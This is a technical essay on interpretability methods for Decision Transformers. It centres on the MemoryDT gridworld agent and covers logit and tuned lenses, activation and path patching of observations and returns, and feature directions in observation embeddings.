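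Bloom trained an agent with PPO until it reliably solved the task. He then recorded 24,000 episodes of its play, a third of them at temperature 1 and two thirds at temperature 5. Temperature divides the action scores before the softmax. If one action's score exceeds another's by 5, the first action is 148 times as likely at temperature 1 but only 2.7 times as likely at temperature 5. The agent therefore often strays from its route at temperature 5, and in some episodes it recovers.

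MemoryDT has a residual stream of 256 numbers and eight attention heads per layer. Its context holds 26 tokens, which is nine timesteps without the last action. Early in an episode, padding fills the unused positions at the front, so when the agent reaches the end of the corridor, its first observation is state token 5 and its current one is state token 9. The network keeps LayerNorm, which Bloom had removed from the model in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, and its MLPs use GeLU, a smooth non-linear function. The action head scores all seven Minigrid actions: forward, left, right, pick up, drop, toggle and done. Only the first three are useful here.

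At a requested return of 0.90, close to the 0.892 a perfect agent would earn, MemoryDT walks down the corridor, turns to the matching object and steps forward. At a requested return of 0, it turns the other way and walks to the wrong object. The left-or-right choice at the wall is the only real decision on the route. After the agent has turned, the model almost always goes forward, even if it had scored the other turn higher one step earlier.

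The model is very confident while it stays on this route. Off the route and at a return of 0, its probabilities spread over many actions, including useless ones such as drop and done, which get no noticeable probability at a return of 0.90. Bloom interprets this as the model imitating the noisier agent. The return token only partly indicates which agent produced an episode, because the noisier agent sometimes succeeds.

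The one exception to the routine occurs when the instruction is a key, the key is on the left and the requested return is about 0.9. The model then does not clearly favour one action at the wall. If it always takes the highest-scoring action, it turns right twice, which brings the instruction back into view, then turns right again to face the key and collects the reward. With the requested return set to 0 in the same situation, it turns right towards the ball 88% of the time, so a right turn can lead either to the wrong object or back to the instruction.

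### The lens at the decision position

Nobody seems to have published a logit-lens study of a Decision Transformer. The architecture nevertheless determines a good deal about what such a study could find. At the decision position of step $t$, the lens after layer $\ell$ is

$$\mathrm{lens}_\ell(t) = W_A\,\mathrm{norm}(x_{s_t}^{\ell}) + b_A$$

where $x_{s_t}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at the current state token, $\mathrm{norm}$ is the final LayerNorm, and $W_A$ and $b_A$ are the action head's weights and bias. For MemoryDT, $W_A$ has seven rows of 256 numbers, and the formula gives seven action scores after the embedding, after layer 1 and after layer 2. After layer 3 it gives the model's actual output.

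*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* shows that this reading is equivalent to setting the outputs of all later layers to zero. In a model without LayerNorm, it would also be a running total of the direct attributions. With $p$ for a preference direction such as left minus right, and $c$ running over the heads and MLPs of layers 1 to $\ell$,

$$p^\top x_{s_t}^{\ell} = p^\top x_{s_t}^{0} + \sum_{c} p^\top c$$

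In Bloom's one-layer model, the lens would therefore have added nothing to the attributions he already had.

The first reading, before any attention, can depend only on the current observation and the timestep, since the return and the earlier observations are at other positions. At the end of MemoryDT's corridor, it must therefore be the same for key and ball instructions, and for returns of 0 and 0.90. Any difference between these runs must appear after an attention layer, and the lens could show which one. If lowering the return raises the combined probability of the four useless actions, the layer where this first happens is a sign of where the return starts to affect the output.

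LayerNorm makes comparing scores across layers as risky as comparing them between decisions. If an early component adds 2 to the preference for left, and the standard deviation of the residual stream then grows from 1 to 4, the preference measured by the lens falls from 2 to 0.5, even though no component has subtracted from it. The ranking of the actions within a layer is more reliable evidence than the sizes of their scores.

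*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also counts the mismatch in format between early and late layers as a critical limitation of the lens. The mismatch can be obvious on text. For the language models BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top guess in more than half the layers is often just the input word. A Decision Transformer can't produce this error, because its input at the decision position is an observation and its outputs are actions. But the state embedding has its own fixed effect on the action scores, as the one-layer model's strong bias against walls showed, and an early reading might reflect little else.

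### Positions that the action head never reads

For a language model, researchers usually display the lens as a grid of layers and positions. Two thirds of that grid would be meaningless for a Decision Transformer. For ten timesteps, the PyTorch implementation computes thirty final vectors and returns only the ten at state tokens.

Multiplying the vector at a return token by $W_A$ produces seven numbers, since the sizes match, but training never used those numbers. One also can't get a prediction of the next state, which follows the return token, because the original model has no trained output map for states.

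Later attention heads read the intermediate vectors at return and action tokens, so training shapes the effect these vectors have through the heads. A better measure of a return token's influence is therefore $p^\top W_{OV}^h x_{R_t}^{\ell}$, where $h$ is a head in the next layer. This measure, which Bloom's first analysis lacked, gives the direct effect on the preference per unit of attention, leaving normalisation aside. The last layer's outputs at these tokens have no effect because no later head reads them.

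Training the model to also predict the next observation from each action token would make more of the grid usable, because the lens could then show that prediction developing at those tokens. Chen and colleagues found that predicting states and returns didn't improve performance, but a researcher might accept the extra training for a model that is easier to study.

### A preference without a concept

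Even at a state token, the lens can only score actions, as the action head does. It has no output for "the instruction was a key" or "the requested return is low". A high score for right would therefore look the same whether the agent was heading for the ball or turning back to check the instruction, as in the look-back exception.

MemoryDT's first observation is another example. It shows both the instruction and the targets, so the model could in principle work out the eventual turn there and send the result to the decision position four steps later. The action head at that first state token learned to output "forward", the correct next action. The lens would show "forward" whether or not the later turn was already present in the vector. (Bloom's patching experiments suggest that information about the instruction does pass from the first observation to the decision position.)

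An invented example shows the same problem across layers. The model has three layers, no LayerNorm and a residual stream of four numbers. The action head copies the first three numbers as the scores for the three actions, forward, left and right, and does not use the fourth. The agent is at the wall, with a key on the left and a ball on the right, and the requested return is high.

| Invented example | Vector, key instruction | Lens: forward / left / right | Vector, ball instruction | Lens: forward / left / right |
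|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.58 / 0.21 / 0.21 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.58 / 0.21 / 0.21 |
| After layer 1 | (0, 0, 0, 3) | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | (0, 0, 0, −3) | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 |
| After layer 2 | (−1, 2, 1, 3) | 0.04 / 0.71 / 0.26 | (−1, 1, 2, −3) | 0.04 / 0.26 / 0.71 |
| After layer 3 | (−1, 4, −1, 3) | 0.01 / 0.99 / 0.01 | (−1, −1, 4, −3) | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.99 |

In layer 1, attention brings in the instruction and stores it in the fourth number. The lens shows no difference between the two runs at this point, although the fourth number already holds all the information that separates them. Layer 2 uses that number to favour a turn, and layer 3 strengthens the preference. A researcher with only the lens would correctly find that the preference for a turn forms in layer 2, but would miss that it depends on the instruction stored in layer 1.

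This limitation also exists for text. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that information a model relies on later may never appear as a top-ranked word. Still, one of around 50,000 possible words might name an intermediate idea, which is very unlikely with only seven actions.

### Bins at every position

The Trajectory Transformer makes a prediction at every position, so the lens is defined at every token. After the last number of the state, the lens gives a prediction of the first action number; after the last action number, the reward; and after the reward, the reward still to come, which a Decision Transformer only takes as input. Janner and colleagues used four layers, so the lens would give four readings before the final output, including one at the embedding.

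Score 40 still means a different quantity at each position within a step, so a grid of top bins would be unreadable without labels for the dimensions. Because bins are ordered numbers, the summaries that researchers use for words can also mislead. Suppose that at some layer bins 40, 41 and 42 each have a probability of 0.22 and bin 90 has 0.34. The top bin is 90, but two thirds of the probability lies in bins 40 to 42. The average is about 58, where there is no probability. A plot of the whole distribution, preferably on the scale of the original quantity, is more informative than either figure. Using that scale is essential with equal-share bins, because one bin may cover a much wider range of velocities than its neighbour.

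Beam search makes the final choice of action, so even a clear reading of the layers would describe only the model's prediction. By default, the search draws candidate actions from the most likely 20% of action bins. An action within that 20% could start the winning candidate even if it looks unlikely in every layer's reading of one pass.

### Fitting a lens for each layer and token type

For text, the tuned lens is a repair for the format problem. It learns a linear map plus a constant that translates each layer's vectors into the final layer's format before the output map is applied, which *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes as giving better-calibrated predictions at intermediate layers. A version for trajectory models would need a separate translation for each layer $\ell$ and each token type $\tau$:

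$$\mathrm{tuned}_{\ell,\tau}(x) = W_A\,\mathrm{norm}(T_{\ell,\tau}\,x + c_{\ell,\tau}) + b_A$$

At state tokens, the obvious training target is the model's own final action probabilities at the same position. Return tokens have no such target, so one would have to use the action probabilities from the state token that follows. The result would measure how well the next action can be predicted before the model has processed the new observation. That might be worth knowing, but the model does not itself make this prediction at the return token.

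The small number of actions also gives a tuned lens in a Decision Transformer nearly the same freedom as a linear probe, a classifier trained from scratch to predict the final action from an intermediate vector. Without the normalisation, the learned part of the formula is the product $W_A T$, a matrix with seven rows and 256 columns. If the seven rows of $W_A$ are linearly independent, a suitable $T$ can make this product any matrix of that size. In a language model, the fixed output map restricts the translation more, because there are more words than dimensions in the residual stream.

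In the invented example, a tuned lens fitted after layer 1 could learn to predict a left turn from a positive fourth number. It would then predict "left" one layer before the model's own action scores favoured it. This would reveal information that the plain lens did not show, but would also make the choice seem to happen earlier than it does.

The full Memory task limits this effect because the targets can swap sides. Let $a$ be 3 for a key instruction and −3 for a ball, and let $b$ be 3 if the key is on the left and −3 if it is on the right. The correct turn is left when $a$ and $b$ have the same sign, and right otherwise. Suppose a linear reading $\alpha a + \beta b + c$ were positive for left and negative for right. Its values for the two left cases, (3, 3) and (−3, −3), sum to $2c$, which must be positive. Its values for the two right cases, (3, −3) and (−3, 3), also sum to $2c$, which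 must be negative, so no linear reading can be correct in all four cases. If a tuned lens at some layer of MemoryDT predicted the correct turn in all four, the model would probably have combined the instruction with the target positions by that layer, rather than only storing them separately.

### Evidence from chess and from MemoryDT's weights

The lens works on at least one policy network without a text vocabulary. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied it to the 15-layer network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Unlike a trajectory model, this network has one token for each square of the board, and its policy head uses all 64 to choose a move. Because the network applies LayerNorm after each addition to the residual stream, they zeroed the later layers' outputs but kept their normalisation. They tested the readings by playing complete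 games with each layer's preferred moves. The Elo rating rose from 351 at the input to 2268 for the full network, most steeply in the last few layers. The correct solution to a chess puzzle often appeared in a middle layer, but the full network chose another move. Steering the network away from a late preference for safe play recovered 71.7% of these lost solutions, which is causal evidence that the lens alone could not have provided.

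The same test would be easy to run on MemoryDT. Each layer's action scores could control the agent at returns of 0.892 and 0, with success measured by how often the agent reached the matching object. Scores read from the embedding should choose the correct turn at the wall only half the time, since they cannot depend on the instruction. The first layer to succeed more than half the time at the high return would be where the lens first gives a usable decision.

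The nearest published measurement on MemoryDT concerns its weights. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. The dot product of that vector with an action's output vector, which Bloom calls congruence after earlier research on GPT-2, gives the neuron's direct effect on that action's score per unit of activity:

$$\mathrm{congruence}(n, k) = u_k^\top w_n$$

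Here $w_n$ is the output vector of neuron $n$, and $u_k$ is the action head's vector for action $k$. Bloom reports that the actions forward, left and right each have more congruent neurons in later layers, and that the dot products get larger. He shows this in a plot without giving numbers. He adds that such a survey might be intractable for a language model because it has so many words, whereas here each neuron has only seven values.

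The pattern fits a model that prepares information in its early layers and turns it into action scores later, in which case early lens readings would be of little use. The architecture would produce some of this pattern anyway, since a neuron in the last MLP can affect the action only through the action head, while an earlier neuron can also pass information to later layers. The rise in magnitude is harder to interpret because a dot product grows with the length of the neuron's vector as well as with its alignment, and Bloom doesn't separate the two. Dividing by the lengths of both vectors would isolate the alignment. Even then, weights can't show whether a neuron is active when the agent reaches the wall, so the measurement can't establish at which layer MemoryDT's turn is determined.

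## 2023 to 2026: patching states, returns and paths

To find out where MemoryDT's choice of turn comes from, a researcher has to change something inside the network and run it again. Activation patching does this in language models with two prompts that differ in one word. A trajectory has no words to swap, so the researcher first has to build two trajectories that differ in one fact about the environment.

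### Building a matched pair of runs

Consider the moment when MemoryDT's agent has walked four steps and faces the wall. The sequence has 26 tokens. Its first real observation, state token 5, is at position 14, and the current one, state token 9, is at position 26. To change only the instruction, one edits state token 5. Each object on each square has its own input, so the edit switches off "key" on the square beside the agent and switches on "ball". The state embedding is linear, so the token changes by

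$$x_{s_5}^{ball} - x_{s_5}^{key} = w_{ball} - w_{key}$$

where $w_{key}$ and $w_{ball}$ are the learned vectors for the two objects on that square. All the other tokens start out identical in both runs.

Later observations must also be consistent with the edit. The safest approach is to change the environment, replay the recorded actions in it, and record the new observations and rewards. On MemoryDT's route, changing the instruction alters only one observation, because the instruction is out of view after the first step. Swapping the two targets would alter more, since the agent can see them from both the start and the end of the corridor, so patching only one of those observations would leave the old arrangement visible in another.

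Some edits have no matched run. For example, if a researcher puts a ball in front of the agent in Dynamic Obstacles, the replayed episode ends in a collision while the original continues. Other edits make the recorded actions implausible, such as moving the goal behind an agent that keeps walking forward. The Memory task avoids both problems because walking four steps forward is the best opening in all four versions.

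Given this pair, activation patching works as it does on text. The original run is the clean one and the edited run is the corrupted one. For a choice between two turns, the restored logit difference uses $LD = z_{left} - z_{right}$. Copying the clean embedding of state token 5 into the corrupted run is a useful check on the code, because it removes the only difference between the runs and so must give a ratio of exactly 1. For a robot with continuous actions, one could compute the same ratio on a single joint's output.

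### Swapping the instruction

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* contains two patching experiments, both on the one situation in which MemoryDT departs from its routine. In that situation, the instruction is a key, the key is on the left and the ball is on the right. The score for left minus the score for right was −0.066, so right was only 1.07 times as likely as left. When Bloom changed the instruction to a ball, the difference became −8.275, making right about 3,900 times as likely.

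He then patched activations between the two runs. Information about the instruction moved "immediately" from state token 5 to state token 9, the decision position. Attention patterns fit this result. In one example Bloom shows, the first head of the first layer attends from the state tokens to state token 5 at requested returns of both 0.90 and 0. Attention alone could not show that the head carries the instruction, because state token 5 also contains the targets and everything else in view. The patch isolates the instruction because it is the only difference between the runs.

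Bloom writes that the requested return in this experiment was 0 and interprets the strong preference for right as deliberate failure, but his other results suggest that the return was 0.90. Turning right is the correct choice when the instruction is a ball and the ball is on the right. At a return of 0 with the original key instruction, the model turns right 88% of the time. Even if it turned left in all the remaining cases, the difference would be ln(0.12/0.88), or −1.99, far from −0.066.

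The follow-up post, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, provides a further hint about which return is correct. It reports that flipping the instruction often reverses the model's preferred turn, but not with a key on the left, a ball on the right and a return of 0.892. A change from −0.066 to −8.275 is such a failure, since both numbers favour right. The route from state token 5 to state token 9 is the same whichever return is correct, but the experiment would be about how the model finds the correct object if the return is 0.90, and how it avoids that object if the return is 0.

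### Changing the return

In the other experiment, Bloom kept the instruction and changed the return-to-go at every position. He gives the return as 0 in the clean run, with a logit difference of −0.066, and 0.90 in the corrupted run, with a difference of −5.096. These two returns also seem to be swapped. A difference of −5.096 makes right 163 times as likely as left, which agrees with the 88% of right turns at a return of 0 if most of the remaining 12% went to the other five actions. Correcting the returns doesn't affect the restored logit difference, which depends only on the scores.

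The patches showed what Bloom calls "some kind of 'collection'", leading to an MLP in layer 1. Patching this MLP recovered 87% of the 5.03 gap, moving the difference from −5.096 to about −0.72. Patching the output of the next MLP recovered nothing. Bloom could not explain this. He thought he might have made a mistake, and added that such interventions take the model off its training distribution.

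The two results are compatible, however. Bloom numbers layers from zero, so they probably concern the middle and last of MemoryDT's three MLPs. The last MLP's output goes only to the action head. Apart from normalisation, patching it at the decision position measures

$$p^\top \left( m^{clean} - m^{corrupted} \right)$$

where $p$ is the preference direction for left minus right. If the last MLP adds −1 to the preference in both runs, patching it recovers nothing, however much the middle MLP matters. The middle MLP's effect could reach the action head directly or through the attention heads of the last layer.

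If Bloom had patched the whole residual stream at the decision position after the last layer, a result of zero would be a mistake. The action head uses only that vector, so the patch would have to recover exactly 1. A patch to a single component need not recover 1, and the effects of such patches need not add up to 1. Explaining the 0.87 would require patching the separate connections out of the middle MLP.

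### Nine copies of the same number

The return is harder to patch than an observation because it appears many times. The Memory task gives a reward only at the end, so every return token has the same value. Bloom also filled the padding with that value, which makes nine copies of the return at the wall, including four for timesteps before the episode began.

If a head at the decision position attends equally to all nine copies of the return, changing one copy changes only a ninth of what the head collects from them. If the model instead acts on the highest return in its context, changing one copy from 0.90 to 0 would have no effect while the other eight stay at 0.90, but changing one copy from 0 to 0.90 while the others stay at 0 would have the full effect. A researcher who tried only one of these patches could conclude that the token was irrelevant, or that it was all that mattered.

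Changing only one copy of the return also produces an impossible episode, because the sequence 0.90, 0, 0.90 implies a reward of 0.90 followed by one of −0.90. Bloom therefore changed the return at all positions, which he calls the only way to keep the input in distribution. The activation patches that follow still mix two returns, because one component uses a requested return of 0.90 while the rest of the network uses 0.

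In tasks with rewards along the way, giving every return token the same value would also be wrong. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, define a suitable edit, which adds one number $g$ to every return in the context window:

$$(\hat R_{t-k+1}, \ldots, \hat R_t) \;\rightarrow\; (\hat R_{t-k+1} + g, \ldots, \hat R_t + g)$$

Adding the same number to every return in an episode preserves the differences between neighbouring returns, and therefore the rewards they imply. Shifting returns of 3, 2 and 2 by −1 gives 2, 1 and 1, and the rewards for the first two steps are still 1 and 0. Yang and Zhang use this shift to train a model, but it would also produce matched runs for patching. The shift has to be small enough to keep the new returns within the range of the training data.

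Before patching, it is worth checking that the requested return changes the model's behaviour. Yang and Zhang tested several Decision Transformer variants, with 30 episodes for each requested return, and found that the request had almost no effect in the simulated robot HalfCheetah. In such a model, the clean and corrupted runs would give nearly the same output. If the gap between them were 0.02, an unrelated change of 0.01 would look as if patching had restored half of it.

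The size of the gap also depends on which two returns are chosen. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* mentions unpublished results suggesting that MemoryDT detects discrete ranges of return. If so, two returns in the same range would produce almost no gap, while two slightly different returns on either side of a boundary could produce a large one.

Zeroing a linear return embedding is an awkward way to remove the return, because asking for a return of 0 also deletes the return's vector from the token. On text, a researcher can compare swapping a word with zeroing its vector. In MemoryDT, zeroing the return's vector would be the same as asking the model to fail.

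The left/right difference also does not measure the return's effect on useless actions such as drop and done. A second measure could, for example the logarithm of the four useless actions' combined probability divided by the combined probability of forward, left and right. A component might strongly affect this measure without affecting the choice of turn.

### Is the return just another token?

A commenter on Bloom's post asked how the return differs from any other input token, given that language models learn to play chess from text. Bloom replied that it is just another token, "except that it has an especially strong relationship with training distribution". The return is unusually predictive because it comes from the labelled record.

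That relationship makes a patch harder to interpret. Editing an observation changes an earlier event in the episode, such as which object the agent saw. Editing the return changes which recorded episodes the current one resembles, and in MemoryDT's data those episodes differ in both where the agent went and how noisily it played. Bloom considered the repeated return token bad for analysis, which was one reason he was thinking of moving to other trajectory models. For BabyAI, a set of gridworld tasks with written instructions, he favoured dropping the return and training by plain imitation.

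A less drastic option is to keep one copy. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that the older returns are redundant. A series of returns contains the same information as the latest return and the rewards received along the way:

$$(\hat R_{t-k+1}, \ldots, \hat R_t) \;\Longleftrightarrow\; (\hat R_t,\; r_{t-k+1}, \ldots, r_{t-1})$$

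Past rewards can improve a decision only if they provide information about the present situation. In the standard theory of partially observed tasks, an agent's best estimate of the hidden state depends only on its observations and actions. The agent can therefore choose its next action using only the latest return and the history of observations and actions.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a Decision Transformer needs earlier returns by using an attention mask that blocks every return except the latest. On nine simulated-robot datasets, the ordinary model scored between 36.2 and 108.6, and the mask changed the score by between −0.7 and +1.5 points, or +0.4 on average. The puzzle game 2048 is closer to MemoryDT's task because its actions are discrete and the only reward is for creating a tile of 128. Both models scored 0.93 on it.

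Their proposed model, the Decoupled Decision Transformer, goes further and leaves returns out of the sequence altogether. The transformer processes only observations and actions, and the latest return then rescales and shifts its final vector $h$:

$$h' = \big(1 + \gamma(\hat R_t)\big) \odot \mathrm{norm}(h) + \beta(\hat R_t)$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ come from a single linear layer. This model beat the ordinary one by 7.7 points on average, although much of that gain came from one dataset, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4. Wang and colleagues suggest that redundant returns interfere with learning. But blocking the older returns in their masking test improved the score by only 0.4 points, which is evidence against this being the main cause. More of the improvement probably comes from how the latest return enters the network, or from the shorter sequence.

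The masking result means that a Decision Transformer can do without the older returns, but an ordinary one may still use them. In the Memory task, all the copies of the return are equal, so training does little to favor the latest. When Bloom set MemoryDT's return to 0, the later return and action tokens in one head began attending to return token 7, two timesteps before the decision. Wang and colleagues also say that the older returns could help when rewards reveal something that the observations do not, or when nearly identical observations lead to very different rewards.

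Nobody seems to have patched either the decoupled model or the masked version. The return would be trivial to locate in the decoupled model because it enters only after the transformer, so every activation inside the transformer is the same whatever return the user requests. Researchers would learn more from the masked version about how attention combines a requested return with a memory. It still has a return in the sequence, and changing the latest one would not leave eight older copies for the decision position to read directly.

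### Path patching with triples

Activation patching traced the instruction from one token to another but did not identify the connections that carried it. Path patching could, by testing connections from one component, the sender, to another, the receiver. Researchers use the name for slightly different procedures. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) calls the test of a single connection "edge patching" and its extension to several connections "path patching". *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that the best-known early version treated only attention heads as separate parts and counted MLPs as part of the direct path between heads. That version would be a poor choice for MemoryDT, where one MLP recovered most of the effect of the return.

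In a trajectory model, each sender and receiver must be specified by position as well as layer. A component adds its output only to its own position, so an MLP or the action head can receive information only from earlier components at the same position. An attention head at position $j$ has three separate inputs: its query from position $j$, and its keys and values from any position $i \le j$. *APP* (2025) notes that the parts of a circuit can be as small as individual query, key and value activations.

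Most of the connections run into attention heads. With $T$ timesteps, and the last action still to be predicted, there are $n = 3T - 1$ tokens and $n(n+1)/2$ pairs of positions. Grouping the pairs by token type, and by whether both tokens are in the same timestep, gives only 15 groups for any context of three or more timesteps. Within one timestep, the causal order allows six combinations: return to return, return to state, return to action, state to state, state to action, and action to action. Between an earlier timestep and a later one, all nine combinations are possible.

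| Timesteps | Tokens | Pairs of positions | Groups by token type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 36 | 15 |
| 9 (MemoryDT) | 26 | 351 | 15 |
| 30 | 89 | 4,005 | 15 |

MemoryDT has eight heads and one MLP in each of three layers. If the embedding counts as a sender and a head's three inputs count as one, there are 240 pairs of a head and an earlier component. Each can connect 351 pairs of positions, which gives 84,240 connections. Heads in the last layer affect the decision only at the decision position, so only 34,840 of these connections could affect the decision. Grouping all 84,240 by token type reduces them to 240 × 15, or 3,600.

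Grouping works particularly well for returns. Patching every connection from earlier return tokens to the current state changes all the earlier copies together, so none of them still supplies the original value. For observations, grouping can hide effects that cancel, such as when one earlier state raises the score for left and another lowers it. A sensible search would start with the groups and split only those with a large effect, although it could still miss groups whose effects cancel.

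### One path from the instruction to the turn

Take the key run as clean and the ball run as corrupted. Suppose a head $h$ in the first layer carries the instruction from state token 5 to state token 9, and the middle MLP then uses it. To test this path, a researcher starts from the corrupted run and calculates how the head's output would change if only the value it takes from state token 5 came from the clean run. Leaving out LayerNorm, the change is

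$$\delta = A^h_{9,5}\, W^h_{OV}\, (w_{key} - w_{ball})$$

where $A^h_{9,5}$ is the head's attention from state token 9 to state token 5 in the corrupted run. The researcher adds $\delta$ to the middle MLP's input at state token 9, records how the MLP's output changes, and passes only that change to the action head:

$$LD_{patched} = LD_{corrupted} + p^\top \big[ m(x^{corrupted} + \delta) - m(x^{corrupted}) \big]$$

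All other components keep their corrupted outputs. With Bloom's figures, a patched difference of −4.17 would mean that this path restores half of the gap between −8.275 and −0.066. The −4.17 is a made-up example, as no one has published the measurement.

If the head sent $\delta$ straight to the action head, it would add $p^\top \delta$ to the preference for left. With the attention held fixed, swapping the targets does not change $\delta$, so this route would push the agent towards the same side wherever the key is, even though the correct turn depends on the key's position. The middle MLP can combine the instruction with the targets visible in the current observation, so its contribution could change sign when the targets swap sides. Testing the path in all four versions of the task would show whether it does.

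The instruction could also take other routes. In each layer it can stay where it is or move to a later position, which gives 91 ways to get from state token 5 to state token 9 in three layers. With eight heads to choose from for each move, there are 30,296 routes, not counting the MLPs. If "immediately" in Bloom's report means that the first layer makes the whole move, only eight of these routes remain, one for each head in that layer.

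### From plans to automated search

In May 2023, Bloom listed path patching as the way to validate his hypotheses about MemoryDT. By October, he and Jay Bailey had written a follow-up, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, on how the model represents its observations. It lists both the circuits and the effect of the return as future work, and Bloom said in the comments that the investigation treated circuits "like a black-box". No path-patching result for a Decision Transformer seems to have appeared since then.

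Path patching does work outside text. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory* (2024) applies it to a transformer trained on working-memory tasks, using pairs of sequences that differ in one token. Like MemoryDT's task, these tasks require the model to store something for later use, but they don't repeat a requested return at every step.

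Bloom also planned to use a stricter test, causal scrubbing, according to the documentation of his code library, *Decision Transformer Interpretability*. A researcher replaces an activation with one from a different input that should be equivalent if the explanation is correct, then checks whether the output stays the same. For example, if a head in MemoryDT carries only the fact that the instruction is a key, replacing its output with its output from an episode with the targets swapped should not change the model's preferred turn. A change would mean that the head also carries information about the targets.

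Checking thousands of connections by hand is impractical, so researchers have automated the search for circuits in language models. ACDC, the method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), repeatedly removes the connections with the smallest measured effect on the output. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes attribution patching, an alternative that needs less compute because it uses gradients to estimate the effects of all connections in one forward and one backward pass.

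The gradient method could fail on returns. If MemoryDT detects ranges of return, its response is nearly flat within a range and changes sharply at the boundary. The gradient within a range would then be close to zero, even for a connection that determines the turn once the return crosses the boundary. Testing each connection separately avoids this problem. MemoryDT is small enough for this, since it has just over a million parameters and 34,840 runs on sequences of 26 tokens need only modest computing.

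After a search, researchers usually test the circuit's faithfulness, meaning whether it still produces the behaviour when everything outside it is replaced. *CircuitKIT* lists zeros, averages and values from another run as possible replacements. In a trajectory model, an average would have to come from the same token type, and preferably the same timestep, because the average of a return token and an observation token represents neither. Zeros would again turn a return token into a request for a return of 0. Values from a matched run avoid both problems.

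*DT-Circuits*, an open-source toolkit by the GitHub user sadhumitha-s, combines many of these methods for Decision Transformers. It builds on TransformerLens, a code library for inspecting language models. It includes a version of the network with access points for reading and changing activations, and separate modules for activation patching and path patching. Its stated aims are to measure how states, actions and returns contribute to the action scores, and to find the minimal set of components that a behaviour requires. An automated search could serve the second aim, but it is unclear whether the toolkit has a working one.

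Nobody seems to have published a validated circuit from the toolkit. MemoryDT would be a good first test because it has only eight cases, from four versions of the task and two requested returns. A circuit that reproduced the model's preference in all eight, including the one where the agent looks back at the instruction, would go beyond anything in Bloom's posts.

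## October 2023: finding features when observations have no vocabulary

Bloom's patching experiments showed that information about the instruction passes from MemoryDT's first observation to the decision position, but not how the model's vectors represent it. In a language model, a researcher could start by comparing the vectors of related words. Gridworld observations have no words to compare, and the same instruction appears on different squares depending on where the agent stands. On 20 October 2023, Bloom and Jay Bailey published *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, which treats the parts of an observation as a substitute vocabulary and uses them to find a direction that represents the instruction.

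### Observations as sums of items

MemoryDT's view is a seven-by-seven grid with 20 yes-or-no inputs per square, or 980 in total. Each input is an item, such as "key at (2,6)" or "green at (2,3)". The coordinates give the column from the left and the row from the top, both starting at zero. The agent always stands at (3,6), in the middle of the bottom row, so (2,6) is the square immediately to its left.

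Every item has its own learned vector of 256 numbers, and the observation token is the sum of the vectors for the items present:

$$O_t = \sum_{i,j,c} I_t(i,j,c)\, f_{i,j,c}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the column and row, $c$ is the object, colour or state, and $f_{i,j,c}$ is the item's vector. $I_t(i,j,c)$ is 1 if the item is in view at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The network adds the timestep embedding separately.

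This code makes observations easy to edit, since a researcher can put a ball on a square by adding one vector. Researchers can also compare items as they would compare words. The integer codes in *Decision Transformer Interpretability* did not allow such edits or comparisons.

As Bloom pointed out in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, the code also gives the model no prior knowledge of space. "Key at (2,6)" and "key at (2,5)" begin training as unrelated random vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. For two random vectors of 256 numbers, it is nearly always between −0.2 and 0.2, so any strong similarity between items is something the model learned.

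The vocabulary has no item for "the instruction is a key". A key that serves as the instruction appears at (2,6) in the first frame, but at (4,2) when the agent looks back from the end of the corridor. If the model has a general representation of the instruction, the model must have built that representation from items at several positions.

Bloom and Bailey add that a sum of item vectors can't compute the task's exclusive-or rule, which they say stops the model from solving the whole task in the first observation. This limit applies only to the embedding, because the first layer's MLP could still combine the instruction with the targets at that token.

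### From 980 vectors to a few directions

Bloom and Bailey began with the lengths of the vectors. Each item's vector starts with a length of about 0.32, and weight decay did not apply to these vectors, so those that mattered little in training stayed short. Keys, balls and "green" items had some of the longest vectors. These included "ball at (2,6)", an instruction seen from the start, and "ball at (0,6)", which is harder to explain because a ball appears there only if the agent has moved it.

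They then tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and UMAP, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Neither was very informative when applied generally. A table of the cosine similarities between all key and ball items worked better, especially after a clustering algorithm put similar items next to each other.

Keys and balls on the same square tended to point in nearly opposite directions. A square can't hold both, so one of them implies the absence of the other. Items that occur together often had similar vectors. For example, "key at (1,2)" and "ball at (5,2)" describe the same arrangement of targets as seen from the start. A third pattern concerned items that never share a frame in ordinary play but call for the same decision, such as keys at (0,5), (2,6) and (4,2). To interpret these groups, Bloom and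 Bailey worked out where the agent would have to stand to see an object on each square:

| Object | Where the agent is | Squares on which it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | At the start | (2,6) |
| Instruction | Looking back from the end of the corridor | (4,2), (4,3) |
| Instruction | After turning early | (1,5), (0,5) |
| Targets | At the start | (1,2), (5,2) |
| Targets | At the end of the corridor, or looking back | (1,6), (5,6) |

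They applied PCA again, but to one group at a time. For a group of $n$ item vectors with mean $\bar f$, the first principal component is the unit vector

$$u = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(u^\top (f_k - \bar f)\big)^2$$

and each later component maximises the same sum at right angles to the earlier ones. Choosing a group that shares a meaning makes it more likely that the direction of greatest variation is the one that carries this meaning.

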